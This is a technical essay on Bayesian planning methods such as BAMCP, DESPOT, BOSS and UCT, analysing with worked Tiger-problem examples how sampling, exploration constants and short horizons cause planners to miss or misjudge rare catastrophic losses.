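The size of the effect depends on how many options there are and how much they differ. If three options are equally good and the errors are normally distributed, the expected disappointment is 0.85 standard deviations of an estimate. With ten options it is 1.54. The disappointment shrinks when one option is clearly better than the others, though more slowly than Smith and Winkler first reported. Their 2007 *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"* gives 0.54 for three options whose true values lie one standard deviation apart, where the original paper had 0.22.

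Errors in estimating a rare catastrophe are far from normally distributed, which makes the selection worse. The planner often overestimates the value of a risky door, always by about 100 points. An option with a certain reward has no estimation error, so it can't benefit from a lucky batch of simulations. The planner therefore compares accurate estimates for safe options with estimates for dangerous ones that are usually too high.

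Correlation between the estimates reduces the optimizer's curse. Ben-Haim reproduces Smith and Winkler's example of two equally good options, each equally likely to look too good or too bad by the same amount. If the errors are independent, the chosen option looks too good 75 per cent of the time. If the errors always have the same sign, it does so 50 per cent of the time and the average disappointment is zero. The effect on a planner therefore depends on whether one hypothesis makes many actions dangerous or each action has its own hypothesis. If all ten doors are deadly under the same hypothesis and the planner uses the same draws for all of them, either they all look harmless or they all look dangerous, so having ten doors is no worse than having one.

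In a decision tree, the planner makes this kind of choice at every node, picking the better-looking option and then averaging over the branches. Gelman's *The optimizer's curse* (2026) describes how an analyst who does this overestimates the value of the whole tree. Gelman adds that the overestimate doesn't necessarily mean the decisions are bad.

In Tiger, 47 per cent of 500-scenario batches have no tiger at the first reassuring node. In those batches, the plan "listen once, then open if reassured, otherwise leave" appears to be worth about +7.4 but is actually worth −7.6. This overestimate is harmless because listening is still the right first step and the agent can draw a new batch before opening the door. But if the agent could instead take a guaranteed 5 points and stop, the overestimate would lead it to turn down the points.

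Ye and colleagues treat the problem as overfitting, since a plan tuned to the sampled scenarios may do badly in the ones the planner never drew. They subtract a penalty from a plan's value for each decision node it contains, which discourages elaborate plans that exploit accidents of the sample. This doesn't help in Tiger, because the reckless plan, "open the door", has one decision node and is penalised less than "listen, then open", which has at least two.

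Their performance guarantee doesn't settle the question either, because its margin of error grows in proportion to the range of rewards. The planner has to detect a difference of about 93 points, but for the single decision to open the door, part of that margin is at least 2,800 points, whatever the value of the bound's free constant. The 2,800 figure assumes 500 scenarios, a search ten steps deep, γ = 0.95 and 90 per cent confidence.

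### A new batch at every step

Like BAMCP, DESPOT replans after each real action, using a new set of scenarios drawn from the current belief. Replanning can correct an earlier mistake if the agent hasn't yet acted on it. But each new set may also omit the catastrophe, so an agent that has behaved well so far can still choose badly later.

Suppose the agent's hearing fails, so that listening provides no information and the probability of a tiger on the right stays at 0.01. With 500 draws per decision, the agent opens the door by mistake only 0.7 per cent of the time. Over 100 decisions, it has a 48 per cent chance of making at least one such mistake. If the first mistake is fatal, that is also its chance of dying.

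Preventing this doesn't take many more draws. To keep the total miss probability over T decisions below δ, a planner needs about ln(T/δ)/p draws per decision. For 100 decisions and a δ of 1 per cent, that is roughly 920 draws per decision, twice as many as if the planner made only one decision.

In the real Tiger problem, the agent's belief changes as it listens, and a reassuring observation makes it more likely to open too early. With 500 draws per decision, the agent opens the right-hand door at the start of a round 0.7 per cent of the time. Otherwise it listens, and 84.3 per cent of the time it hears a reassuring observation, after which it opens the door 41 per cent of the time. It therefore opens too early within its first two decisions in about 35 per cent of rounds. Nearly all of these openings follow one reassuring observation, when the chance that the tiger is behind the door is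 about 1 in 560. The agent could therefore play hundreds of rounds, collecting +10 for each early opening, before anything suggested that it was opening too soon.

### Rules that open the door by design

BAMCP and DESPOT average over their draws, so with enough draws they stop opening the door when their belief is still the prior. Other methods for unknown environments use their beliefs differently, and for some of them more computing time makes no difference. The table treats the tiger's two possible positions as two models and gives the probability that each rule opens the right door immediately.

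| Rule | What it plans with | Probability of opening at the prior |
|---|---|---|
| Exact Bayes | Both models, with their weights, and what it will learn | 0 |
| Posterior mean | One average model | 0 |
| Averaging over draws | n sampled models | 0.725 at n = 32, 0.007 at n = 500 |
| Thompson sampling | One sampled model | 0.99 |
| BOSS | The best case among K sampled models | About 0.98 at K = 5, if it breaks ties at random |
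| Exploration bonus | The average model plus a reward for novelty | 0 or 1, depending on the bonus |

An agent that plans with the posterior mean gives the catastrophe its full weight, so it doesn't open the door. But it is greedy by design, in that it holds its belief fixed while planning and ignores what it could learn. It listens only because every other action is worse. If it could wait without penalty, it would wait forever, even though listening twice and then deciding has a positive value.

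Thompson sampling draws one model and acts as if it were true, which is the n = 1 case of the miss probability. It opens the right-hand door 99 per cent of the time and the left-hand door, where the tiger almost certainly is, 1 per cent of the time. It never listens, because every model it could draw fixes the tiger's position. Amin and colleagues call this approach probability matching, because the agent takes each action with the probability it assigns to that action being best. The size of a possible loss affects the choice only by determining which action is best under each model, so raising the penalty from 10,000 to 10 million would leave the probability of opening the right-hand door at 0.99.

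BOSS (Best of Sampled Set), described by Asmuth, Li and colleagues (2012) in *A Bayesian Sampling Approach to Exploration in Reinforcement Learning*, is deliberately optimistic. It draws K models and merges them into one that contains K versions of every action, each with the consequences from a different draw. The agent plans as though it could choose any version, so a door counts as safe if it is safe in any of the K models. At the Tiger prior with K = 5, the right door looks unsafe only if all five draws put the tiger behind it, which happens once in 10 billion batches. If some draws put the tiger behind the left door and others put it behind the right, both doors look safe, and the agent may well open the left one.

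Asmuth and colleagues choose K with the same formula as the miss probability, but they want to avoid missing good models rather than catastrophic ones. If P is the posterior weight of models at least as good as the real environment, (1 − P)ᴷ is the probability of drawing none of them. Their proof calls for 59 models to keep that probability to 10 per cent, but they used five in their experiments.

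BOSS also keeps the same models until the agent has tried some action in some state B times, and in one experiment B was 10. If the tiger were always behind the right-hand door, an agent that had settled on that door would open it ten times before BOSS drew new models.

The theory behind BOSS permits this. Asmuth and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the agent's behaviour is close to optimal on all but a limited number of steps. But they define optimal as the best the agent could do from its current state. After an irrecoverable loss, that best is very little, so the agent can easily meet the standard from then on.

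In *Smarter Sampling in Model-Based Bayesian Reinforcement Learning*, Castro and Precup developed a variant, usually called SBOSS, that decides how many models to draw for each action. It divides the posterior variance of each transition probability by a constant ε and rounds the largest result up. SBOSS therefore draws more models for actions the agent knows little about, but the number does not depend on how good or bad the outcomes would be. For the machine with 99 safe runs and one breakdown, the variance of the breakdown probability is about 0.0001. At ε = 0.01, a value Castro and Precup used, SBOSS draws a single model, however much damage a breakdown would do. *Benchmarking for Bayesian Reinforcement Learning* tested values of ε down to one in a million, at which SBOSS would draw 99 models for this machine.

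More draws wouldn't make SBOSS more careful, because it merges its models in the same optimistic way as BOSS. Guez and colleagues ran it with between 2 and 32 samples on several standard problems, and with more samples it explored too much and earned less reward. BAMCP improved with more planning time on the same problems. The optimizer's curse explains the difference, since the best of ten noisy estimates is further above the truth than the best of three. Merging more models therefore raises SBOSS's value estimates. BAMCP averages over its models, so adding more brings its estimates closer to the truth.

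An exploration bonus also makes a planner optimistic. Bayesian Exploration Bonus (BEB) plans with the posterior mean but adds a reward for actions the agent has seldom tried. At the Tiger prior, the agent would open the unopened door only if the door's bonus exceeded the bonus for listening by about 89 points. After one reassuring observation, a difference of 7 points would be enough. Guez and colleagues tried bonus settings from 0.5 to 20 and found that BEB performed best with a different setting in each problem. A designer who chose a setting based on results from harmless problems would therefore have no reason to expect it to suit a dangerous one.

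The evidence for these rules comes largely from such harmless problems. In the Chain problem, where an agent moves along five states and every reward is 0, 2 or 10, Asmuth and colleagues report that BOSS collected 3,651 points in 1,000 steps when the agent had to learn how often each of its two actions failed. The posterior-mean agent collected 3,257, and the best possible policy scores 3,677. When the agent knew less about the structure of the problem, Thompson sampling scored 3,158 and BOSS 3,003. An optimistic agent in Chain loses a few steps when it is wrong, and can always go back to the start and try something else.

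## Does tree search correct the error or enlarge it?

The chance of missing a catastrophe depends on how many draws test the risky action, and BAMCP sets that number during the search. UCT selects actions more often when they have done well so far, so the early draws determine which actions the later ones test.

### Before and after the first tiger

This example uses the asymmetric Tiger problem at its prior, with 500 simulations. To keep the arithmetic simple, it covers a single round, treats listening as a sure return of 3 (about the value of the careful plan), and sets the exploration constant c to 11, the difference between the ordinary rewards of +10 and −1.

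UCT simulates an action more often when it overestimates the action's value, which gives it more chances to discover the error. Suppose no simulation has yet found the tiger behind the right door. The door's average is +10, so UCT keeps returning to it, and about 488 of the 500 simulations end up opening it. The probability that all 488 miss the tiger is 0.7 per cent. It would be 19 per cent if the planner had divided its simulations equally among the three actions.

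If the twentieth simulation of the door draws the tiger, the average drops to about −490, and a bonus scaled to ordinary rewards is too small to offset the drop. UCT would try the door again only after the logarithm of the total number of simulations passed 40,000, which will never happen. The planner correctly decides to listen, but its estimate for the door stays at −490 when the true value is −90.1.

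This behaviour also weakens the optimizer's curse. With ten tempting doors, each with its own 1 per cent chance of a tiger, 500 draws per door left at least one looking harmless in about 6 per cent of searches. UCT drops a door when a tiger appears and moves on to those that still look harmless, so exposing all ten takes about 1,000 draws on average. With the same total of 5,000 draws, the chance that any door still looks harmless is below one in a thousand.

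### Why the averages come out too low

Statisticians have studied the same effect in experiments where researchers choose each sample based on earlier results. *Why Adaptively Collected Data Have Negative Bias* (Nie, Tian and colleagues, 2017) proves that the resulting averages are too low, or at best correct, under two conditions. Raising an option's average must never make the rule less likely to sample that option, and one option's results must not affect the choice among the others. Greedy rules and upper-confidence rules like UCT's meet both conditions.

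This happens because an option that gets lucky early is sampled more, which pulls its average back toward its true value, while an option that gets unlucky early is sampled little or not at all, so its average stays low. For example, suppose you toss two fair coins once each, then toss a second time whichever did better (the first coin, if they tie). Each coin's expected share of heads is then 7/16 instead of 1/2.

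The bias is much larger in Tiger. If the planner stops opening the door after it first draws the tiger, its final estimate for the door averages about −455 over many searches, five times worse than the true value. This is consistent with the lemma about root sampling, because the tiger still accounts for 1 per cent of all door-opening draws pooled across those searches. The average estimate is biased because searches that draw the tiger early stop with a very high share of tigers, while those that draw it late end with a share only slightly below 1 per cent.

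According to *Are sample means in multi-armed bandits positively or negatively biased?* (2019), the overall bias can be positive or negative, because sampling the promising options lowers averages while picking the winner at the end raises the reported average. Both effects occur here, since the door's estimate is far too low across all searches, but in the 0.7 per cent of searches that end by choosing the door, it is +10, about 100 points too high.

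More exploration reduces the downward bias, but slowly. Wang, Chen and Lu (2026), in *Sharp Characterization of Bias in Post-Bandit Inference*, show that under UCB1, the bandit rule on which UCT is based, the bias measured in standard errors shrinks only as 1/√(log T) after T samples, except for an option that is the single best. Rules that explore more have less bias but collect less reward while sampling. (These are results for large T, and a few hundred draws of a one-in-a-hundred loss are probably too few for them to apply closely.)

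For a planner, that lost reward is only simulated. *Simple Regret Optimization in Online Planning for Markov Decision Processes* (Feldman and Domshlak, 2012) criticises UCT for trying to collect as much reward as possible during the search, when only the action the agent takes afterwards matters. Meeting the tiger in simulation does no harm, so the planner has no reason to avoid that door for the rest of the search.

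### Setting the exploration constant

UCT's behaviour depends on the units of reward. Multiplying every reward by 1,000 without changing c makes the exploration bonus negligible. Designers therefore tie c to the range of returns, which they have to estimate. Silver and Veness set c to the highest return in some trial runs minus the lowest return in some random rollouts. They report good results, but a loss that never occurs in the rollouts can't affect c. If a catastrophe occurs in one rollout in 10,000, a sample of 1,000 rollouts will miss it about 90 per cent of the time.

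Setting c to the full range, including the catastrophe (c = 10,010), makes the sampling nearly even. The planner would then keep sampling the door after one early tiger, so its estimate would be less biased. But the door would get only about 180 of the 500 simulations even while it looked harmless, which would raise the probability of missing the tiger from 0.7 to 16 per cent.

A large exploration constant also lowers the estimated value of listening, which is useful only if the agent chooses well afterwards. In a round that ends when a door opens, listening once and then acting at random has an expected return of about −96, compared with −90.1 for opening the right-hand door immediately. A search that explores almost evenly at every level would therefore tend to rank opening that door above listening, even if it gave the tiger its correct weight.

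Nguyen and Ramanujan (2022), in *Lookahead Pathology in Monte-Carlo Tree Search*, prove that more searching makes UCT's decisions worse in a family of two-player games where every wrong move loses, if c is large enough. This happens even when UCT evaluates positions perfectly, because nearly even sampling makes the averages of good and bad moves converge. The constant has to be very large, about 3,200 for a search of 500 nodes with payoffs of +1 and −1. Their theorem doesn't cover Tiger, but good and bad later choices are blurred there in the same way.

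### Fewer tests further down

Self-correction is strongest at the root because every simulation passes through it. While the door looks harmless, only about 11 of the 500 simulations begin by listening. Each of these has a 0.0015 chance of placing the tiger on the right and still producing a reassuring sound, so in about 98 per cent of such searches no simulation tests the plan "listen once, then open" against the tiger.

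Suppose instead that the planner finds the tiger after 100 simulations and spends the other 400 on listening. The branch where listening is reassuring then receives 0.6 tiger draws on average, and in 55 per cent of searches it receives none. The agent can search again after it has actually listened. The most UCT can then do is simulate opening the door in almost every draw, but the tiger is now so rare that 488 such draws still miss it 42 per cent of the time.

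Errors in the other direction also last longer at nodes with few visits. After one return of −10,000, the average needs 1,000 returns of +10 to get back to zero. *Understanding Sampling Style Adversarial Search Methods* (Ramanujan, Sabharwal and Selman, 2012) derives a general formula for this delay. For example, a node with 1,000 visits and an average of 0 needs about 2,333 consecutive wins worth +1 to reach an average of 0.7.

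The delay can bias the search against listening first. When UCT explores the position after listening, it tries every action at least once, including opening the left door, which usually loses 100 points. If listening has been simulated 11 times, one such trial lowers its average return by about nine points. Opening the right door immediately involves no later choices, so its average isn't lowered in this way.

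### The D-chain

The most dramatic results about UCT concern a good outcome that can be reached only through choices that look poor. *Bandit Algorithms for Tree Search* (Coquelin and Munos, 2007) describes the D-chain problem, in which an agent can leave or continue at each of D steps. With D = 10, leaving immediately gives a reward of 0.9, leaving one step later gives 0.8, and so on down to 0. Continuing all ten times gives 1, the highest reward, but every further step looks like a mistake until a simulation reaches the end.

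For a simulation to continue at some node, the bonus for continuing must make up for the lower average, a difference of at least 1/D. Write N for the number of visits to that node and n for the number that continued. With the version of the bonus that Coquelin and Munos analyse, this requires

√(2 ln N / n) ≥ 1/D, and so N ≥ exp(n / 2D²)

The number of visits a node needs is therefore exponential in the number its successor needs. Repeating this up the chain produces a tower of exponentials, exp(exp(…)), whose height grows in proportion to D.

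The original proof had a gap. If n starts at 1 or 2, n/2D² is nearly zero and the tower never starts to grow. Orseau and Munos fix this in *Super-Exponential Regret for UCT, AlphaGo and Variants* by showing that the number of visits at least doubles with each step toward the root. After enough doublings the exponential growth dominates, which leaves a tower of about D − 3 log₂ D − 3 exponentials. At D = 16 that is a single exponential, e³², or about 80 trillion simulations, in a tree with only 65,536 leaves. At D = 32 the tower has about 14 exponentials.

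They prove similar bounds for two other rules. One uses the bonus √(√N / n), which has the same form as the bonus in Shah and colleagues' corrected UCT. It needs at least 2^1024 simulations at D = 32. The other is the rule in AlphaGo, the Go program, and its successors, under the assumption that the program's learned preferences favour neither action. At D = 20 and a bonus coefficient of 2, it needs at least 2^256 simulations. (These figures come from the paper's formulas. Its own worked examples are larger than the formulas give.)

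These are all lower bounds on the time until a simulation first reaches the best leaf, in one deterministic problem where ties go to the exit. UCT also does badly on chains too short for the corrected bound to apply. *Monte Carlo Tree Search with Boltzmann Exploration* (Painter, Baioumy and colleagues, 2024) reports that UCT recommended taking the exit at the first step of a 10-chain. That mistake loses only 0.1, because the exit is worth nearly as much as the end.

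### Hidden rewards and hidden dangers

The D-chain argument doesn't apply directly to a hidden catastrophe. UCT neglects the end of the chain because the path there looks bad, but the path to a hidden catastrophe usually looks good, so UCT follows it often. If only chance determines whether an action that looks good leads to catastrophe, and the total probability is 1 in 1,000, UCT first samples the loss after about 1,000 simulations of that action, whether the loss occurs at the first step or the tenth. Depth matters only if the loss also depends on later actions that the search seldom tries.

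It also matters whether the agent controls the last step. If a corridor leads to two doors, one worth +10 and the other −10,000, and the agent knows which is which, the corridor's true value is +10 because the agent can choose the first door. But if 99 of the 100 simulations that entered the corridor took the good door and one took the deadly one, UCT's average for entering is −90.1. That is the same as the value of opening the right door in Tiger, where the agent can't avoid the risk by choosing better.

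With enough simulations, the corridor's average would climb to +10, because UCT would almost always take the good door. With a small exploration constant, the corridor may never get that many simulations. UCT tries both doors within its first few visits, the average falls to thousands below zero, and the search moves to other branches. As in the D-chain, a good branch now looks bad. UCT can therefore overweight a trap the agent could easily avoid and, in a short search, underweight one that depends on chance.

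The D-chain is more directly relevant when the careful plan is the branch that UCT has trouble finding. Suppose a machine needs a ten-step inspection that reveals nothing until the last step, so every earlier step looks like wasted effort. UCT may abandon the inspection and compare only running the machine with leaving it off. The agent then runs the machine if the search has missed the possible breakdown, but may leave a good machine idle if the search has sampled it.

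Two-player games are different again, because the opponent looks for moves that exploit a mistake. Ramanujan and colleagues built game trees 20 levels deep in which one first move wins and the other loses to correct play but looks better on a small sample. When both players' winning strategies were shallow, UCT took 36 iterations to settle on the right value after lucky first samples and 148 after unlucky ones. When the opponent's strategy was deep in the tree, UCT took 560 and 3,800. They warn that a player short of time could choose the losing move. A BAMDP has no opponent choosing the worst outcome, so these figures are weak evidence about the risk there, but they do show how long unlucky first samples can distort the estimates of an averaging search.

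### What modified versions guarantee

Coquelin and Munos propose a safer version of UCT that multiplies the exploration bonus by a factor that grows exponentially with the remaining depth, so that the bonus gives a true upper bound on each node's value with high probability. In a tree ten levels deep, the factor for the root's actions is nearly 4,800, so the planner samples them almost evenly for a long time. Another of their algorithms saves work by assuming that outcomes within a good branch are similar, an assumption that fails when one leaf is catastrophic and the rest are ordinary.

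Later work uses a smaller bonus and proves how quickly the error shrinks. *On the Convergence Rate of MCTS for the Optimal Value Estimation* (2024) notes that Shah and colleagues' main theorem assumes a single optimal policy as well as deterministic transitions. In *Power Mean Estimation in Stochastic Monte-Carlo Tree Search*, Dam, Maillard and Kaufmann (2024) prove the same convergence rate for random environments, including those where danger depends on chance. Their proof requires a clear gap between the best and second-best actions, and the right exploration constant depends on that gap, which is unknown before planning.

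Dam and colleagues also change how a node combines the values of its actions, using a power mean, which lies between the plain average and the maximum. The average is too low because it includes bad actions the search tried while exploring, and the maximum is too high because it favors lucky estimates. In the corridor example, with 10,000 added to every return to make them all positive, a power of 2 raises the estimate from −90 to about −40. The method still takes a plain average over chance outcomes, so the estimate for the Tiger door stays at −90.1.

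*Graph-Based Stochastic Power-UCT* (2026) extends the guarantee to searches that merge identical states at the same depth. In Tiger, the nodes for "left, then right" and "right, then left" could pool their draws, which would help where deep nodes have few visits of their own.

Two other methods make the probability of a wrong recommendation fall exponentially with the number of simulations. Feldman and Domshlak's BRUE uses one part of each simulation to explore and another to estimate the value of the best plan found so far. Painter and colleagues' Boltzmann Tree Search picks actions at random, favouring those with higher estimates but giving every action a minimum probability, so it keeps testing a door after one early tiger. It takes the maximum over the agent's choices and the average over chance, as the corridor requires. If no tiger has been drawn at a node, however, the maximum still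 favours opening the door.

Exponential convergence can also start slowly. Proofs of this kind rely on bounds in which the number of simulations grows with the square of the ratio between the reward range and the gap in value between actions. In Tiger, the gap is 93 points and the range is 10,010, so the squared ratio is about 11,600, before accounting for depth. Yet a few hundred draws of the door are usually enough to stop the agent from opening it.

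## What does a short planning horizon hide?

In Tiger, the loss comes as soon as the agent opens the tiger's door, so it appears in any simulation that samples the tiger behind a door and opens that door. Other losses come long after the action that causes them. If every simulation stops before the loss occurs, the planner will miss the catastrophe no matter how many simulations it runs.

### Where the planner stops

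Suppose an action brings a reward of 10 now. Under a hypothesis with probability 0.01, it also causes a loss of 10,000 twenty steps later, and nothing the agent does in between can prevent it. At γ = 0.95, the action's expected value is

10 − 0.01 × 0.95²⁰ × 10,000 ≈ 10 − 35.8 = −25.8

An exact agent would refuse if it could instead do nothing for a reward of 0. A planner that looks 15 steps ahead and counts all later rewards as zero calculates a value of +10 and accepts.

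Kearns, Mansour and Ng (2001), in *A Sparse Sampling Algorithm for Near-Optimal Planning in Large Markov Decision Processes*, give a limit on how much a planner can overlook in this way. If no reward is larger than Rmax in absolute value, the rewards from step D onward can add up to at most

γᴰ · Rmax / (1 − γ)

Their planner samples a few possible next states for every action, repeats this down to a fixed depth and gives the leaves a value of zero. It chooses the depth that brings this limit down to a tolerated error ε. BAMCP uses a looser rule and ends a simulation once γᵈ · Rmax falls below ε. Each later discounted reward is then below ε, but their sum could still reach ε/(1 − γ), or 20 when ε = 1 and γ = 0.95.

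Both rules depend on what the designer enters for Rmax. Kearns and colleagues define it by the absolute value of the reward, so it has to cover losses. A designer who took it to mean the largest ordinary reward would enter 10 instead of 10,000, and BAMCP would then stop after 45 steps instead of 180. The table shows how much loss each cut-off can hide at γ = 0.95. Its last column gives the discounted expected loss from a one-in-a-hundred chance of losing 10,000 at the first step the planner leaves out.

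| Cut-off | Steps | Expected loss left out |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed depth | 15 | 46 |
| BAMCP's rule, ε = 1, Rmax = 10 | 45 | 9.9 |
| Fixed depth | 50 | 7.7 |
| BAMCP's rule, ε = 1, Rmax = 10,000 | 180 | 0.01 |
| Kearns and colleagues' rule, ε = 1, Rmax = 10,000 | 238 | 0.0005 |

Guez and colleagues used the two fixed depths for BFS3, a rival tree-search planner, when they compared it with BAMCP. They also prevented BFS3 from assigning any future a value below zero, which suits problems without losses but would rule out a catastrophe in advance.

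A planning horizon of 45 steps is just long enough for the action in the example, because a loss that far away has an expected value of 9.9, less than the reward of 10. BAMCP's rule gives a horizon of 180 steps when Rmax covers the loss because the rule doesn't account for how unlikely the loss is. But if the loss had a probability of 0.05, it could outweigh the reward from as far as 76 steps away. A planner that stopped at 45 steps would then accept an action whose loss came at step 60, even though that loss had an expected value of 23.

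Longer simulations also take more time. In the method of Kearns and colleagues, computation grows exponentially with depth, and they show that this is unavoidable without further assumptions. A BAMCP simulation takes time roughly in proportion to its length, so a planner with time for 500 simulations of 45 steps could run only about 125 of 180 steps. Even if all of them tested the risky action, the chance of never sampling a hypothesis with a probability of one in a hundred would rise from 0.7 to 28 per cent. With a fixed time budget, lengthening the horizon to include a late catastrophe therefore makes it more likely that the planner will never sample the hypothesis that predicts it.

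### Planning again at every step

Many current planners look only a few steps ahead. *HaM-World* (2026) describes one that uses a learned model of its environment to plan six steps at a time, and notes that the official horizon for TD-MPC2, a similar system, is three steps. Both replan after every real step. In tests on four control tasks, the best horizon was between 6 and 14 steps. At 20 steps, returns on three of the tasks were 9 to 86 per cent lower than at the usual horizon, because errors in the learned model build up over a long simulation.

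Replanning can make a short horizon harmless if the agent can still change course when the danger comes within the horizon. In the example, the loss first comes within a 15-step planner's horizon six steps after the action, when the expected loss has grown to about 49 points. If the agent can cancel the loss at that point by giving up 30 points, it will, but on balance it will have lost about 12 points by taking an action it should have refused. If it can't cancel the loss, replanning only reveals the risk after the agent has taken it.

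The horizon therefore has to reach from the last safe choice to the loss. *Bridging RL Theory and Practice with the Effective Horizon* (2023) defines an environment's effective planning window as the smallest number of steps a planner can look ahead and still always choose optimally. If the only decision is whether to take the action in the example, the window is 21 steps, counting the action itself. With two actions per step, extending the horizon from 15 steps to 21 multiplies the number of action sequences by 64.

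### Staying out of danger for the wrong reason

A short horizon removes later benefits as well as later losses. In the version of Tiger where the tiger never moves, opening the right-hand door at the prior is worth about +100, because a safe opening lets the agent collect +10 at every later step. If the agent cannot listen but can leave for a reward of 0, an exact planner therefore opens the door. A planner that looks only ten steps ahead omits most of those later rewards, so it values opening the door at about −20 and leaves.

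Lidayan and colleagues define both a value of information and a value of opportunity for each BAMDP state. The value of opportunity is what the agent could expect from its physical situation if it had learned nothing. A short horizon can hide both a loss in the value of opportunity and the benefit of an observation that would have helped the agent avoid that loss.

Decision analysts have long used an extreme version of this shortcut. *An Approximate Nonmyopic Computation for Value of Information* (Heckerman, Horvitz and Middleton, 2013) reports that they usually assume only one more test will take place, because considering every possible sequence of tests is intractable. In a single round of asymmetric Tiger with the option to leave, this assumption gives the wrong answer. Opening the right door is still worth −7.8 after one reassuring observation, so the agent would leave regardless of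 what it heard, and the observation would only use up a point. Listening twice before deciding is worth +2.9, but an agent that considers one observation at a time leaves at once, safely but without the reward.

*Semi-Myopic Sensing Plans for Value Optimization* (2009) notes that one measurement step can consist of a fixed number of measurements. Treating "listen twice" as one step would solve the problem here, although the designer would need to know that two is the right number. *Call the Dentist! A (Con-)Cavity in the Value of Information* (2024) argues that even a little information has positive value under a natural measure of how much information there is. That result doesn't help an agent whose only test gives one observation at a time, with 85 per cent reliability.

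Another shortcut errs in the opposite direction by assuming that one trial will reveal everything. *Bayesian Sparse Sampling for On-line Reward Optimization* (Wang, Lizotte and colleagues, 2005) uses this shortcut, the myopic value of perfect information, for comparison. It adds a bonus to each action's expected value, equal to the average gain from learning exactly what the action is worth. Suppose the agent has heard one reassuring observation and must now either open the right door or leave. The door is safe with probability 0.998, and learning that it is safe would be worth 10, so the bonus is almost 10. The door's score rises from −7.8 to +2.2, and the agent opens it. The bonus is calculated as if the agent could find out whether the door is safe before deciding, but it can only find out by opening the door. The bonus makes more sense in a bandit, where the agent will face the same choice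 many times and can use what it learns.

Wang and colleagues' planner searches a small tree of possible futures and updates the belief along each branch. Even with trees one or two steps deep, it earned more than the myopic rules in a five-armed bandit. At each leaf, the planner multiplies the highest expected immediate reward by the number of steps left. This accounts for rewards beyond the tree in a bandit, but could make the planner's choices worse when a loss is delayed. If a machine earns 10 per step and may explode at step 20, the planner values a leaf at step 2 by counting 10 for every remaining step and subtracting nothing for the explosion.

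A task that Guez and colleagues built from a data set of 8,124 mushrooms shows how excessive caution can reduce an agent's reward. Eating an edible mushroom earns 5 points, eating a poisonous one loses 15, and ignoring one earns 0. About 52 per cent are edible, so eating a mushroom at random loses 4.6 points on average. An agent that initially knew only this proportion and considered only the current mushroom would never eat any, so it would never learn to tell them apart. BAMCP, which counts the later benefit of learning, earned a positive return without any initial examples.

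### When a shorter horizon does better

Designers also have a statistical reason to plan less far ahead. In *The Dependence of Effective Planning Horizon on Model Accuracy*, Jiang, Kulesza and colleagues (2015) generated 1,000 random MDPs and estimated a model of each from 5 to 50 short recorded runs. They planned with various discount factors and evaluated the resulting policies at γ = 0.99. The best discount factor for planning was on average below 0.65, and it rose with more data.

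Jiang and colleagues explain this as overfitting. A planner that looks further ahead can choose among more policies, so it is more likely to pick one that exploits errors in the model. When only the next reward counts and there are no ties, only one policy can be optimal, whatever transitions the model predicts. They found a similar pattern when they ran UCT with an accurate simulator on RockSample, a standard POMDP. An intermediate depth earned the most reward, and the best depth grew as they increased the number of simulations from 5,000 to 100,000.

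These results don't carry over easily to rare catastrophes. In the random MDPs, average rewards lay between 0 and 1, and the theory assumes that no reward is negative. Under that assumption, ignoring the distant future can only make a plan look worse, but ignoring a delayed loss can make it look better. Adding 10,000 to every reward in the example would make them all non-negative, but the theory would then allow for a loss of about 100,000 points from planning at γ = 0.9 instead of 0.95.

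A lower discount factor works like a gradual cut-off. In the example, the expected loss outweighs the reward of 10 only if γ is above about 0.89. At γ = 0.85, the discounted expected loss is 3.9, so the planner accepts the action. Jiang and colleagues suggest choosing the discount factor by cross-validation, which means computing policies from one part of the data and testing them on the rest. If the catastrophe never occurred in the data, cross-validation could not penalise a discount factor that is too low to account for it.

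Lefebvre and Durand (2024), in *On Shallow Planning Under Partial Observability*, prove a bound indicating that a short planning horizon does little harm if all states have similar values, or if the agent's actions hardly affect which state comes next. They conclude that short horizons may be especially useful when the agent can't fully observe its situation. An avoidable catastrophe meets neither condition, because ruin is far worse than the other states and the agent's action determines whether it reaches that state.

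### The information horizon

Once an agent knows which model is true, it has nothing left to learn and can follow the best policy for that model. In *Planning to the Information Horizon of BAMDPs via Epistemic State Abstraction*, Arumugam and Singh (2022) use this fact to work out for how many steps a Bayes-adaptive planner has to track its beliefs. A policy's information horizon is the first step by which the agent is certain of the model, whatever has happened along the way. The information horizon of the BAMDP is the largest such value over all policies.

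If the information horizon is finite, the planner can solve each candidate model separately and put those solutions at the leaves, without any truncation error. But the horizon is infinite if even one policy may leave the agent uncertain. In Tiger, listening never produces certainty, because each observation is only 85 per cent reliable. In the delayed-loss example, only policies that take the risk have a finite information horizon. An agent that always refuses the action never finds out whether the catastrophe hypothesis was true, so the safest policies prevent the planner from using this shortcut.

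A planner could still use the known models' solutions to evaluate its leaves before the agent is certain which model is correct. Hindsight optimization does something similar. Ye and colleagues explain that it finds the best plan for each sampled scenario separately and averages their values, which gives an upper bound on the true value. Like a rollout policy that knows the sampled model, it always opens the safe door in Tiger, so a room with two closed doors appears to be worth +10. If the agent has to open one of them immediately after entering, the room's true value at the prior is −90.1, so the planner would enter when it should stay out.

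### What rollouts add at the edge of the tree

A rollout is the part of a BAMCP simulation beyond the search tree. In the delayed-loss example, a rollout includes the loss if it reaches step 20 under the catastrophe hypothesis. If the loss depends on the agent's later actions, the estimate also depends on the rollout policy.

Random rollouts exaggerate dangers that a competent agent would avoid. On a path along a cliff where one of the four possible moves at each step leads over the edge, 94 per cent of ten-step random rollouts end in a fall, even if the agent knows which move to avoid. As with the corridor that leads to two doors, the estimate improves only if the search revisits the path often enough for UCT's choices to replace the random moves.

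Random rollouts can also miss a danger that arises only from sustained behaviour. Suppose a machine explodes if the agent runs it for 20 steps in a row. A rollout that tosses a coin at each step to decide whether to run the machine will run it 20 times in a row about once in a million attempts. Guez and colleagues warn that the rollout policy matters when rewards require a carefully selected sequence of actions, and the same is true when losses require one.

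Random rollouts are often good enough in ordinary problems. *Bridging RL Theory and Practice with the Effective Horizon* measures how far ahead a planner must look if it evaluates the leaves with random rollouts. This distance was shorter than the effective planning window in 82 per cent of the environments tested.

BAMCP can also learn its rollout policy from the agent's real experience. In their experiments, Guez and colleagues used a policy that chose the action with the highest learned value half the time and a random action otherwise. They note that this steers rollouts toward places where the agent has already found high rewards. If a danger is somewhere the agent has never been, these rollouts will tend to turn back before reaching it, and the resulting estimate will be misleading if the real agent would keep going.

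Such a policy can also lead the planner to overestimate a danger, because the learned values depend on the physical state and not on what the agent has observed during the simulation. If running a machine has always gone well, the simulated agent will often keep running it after a warning that would have made the real agent stop.

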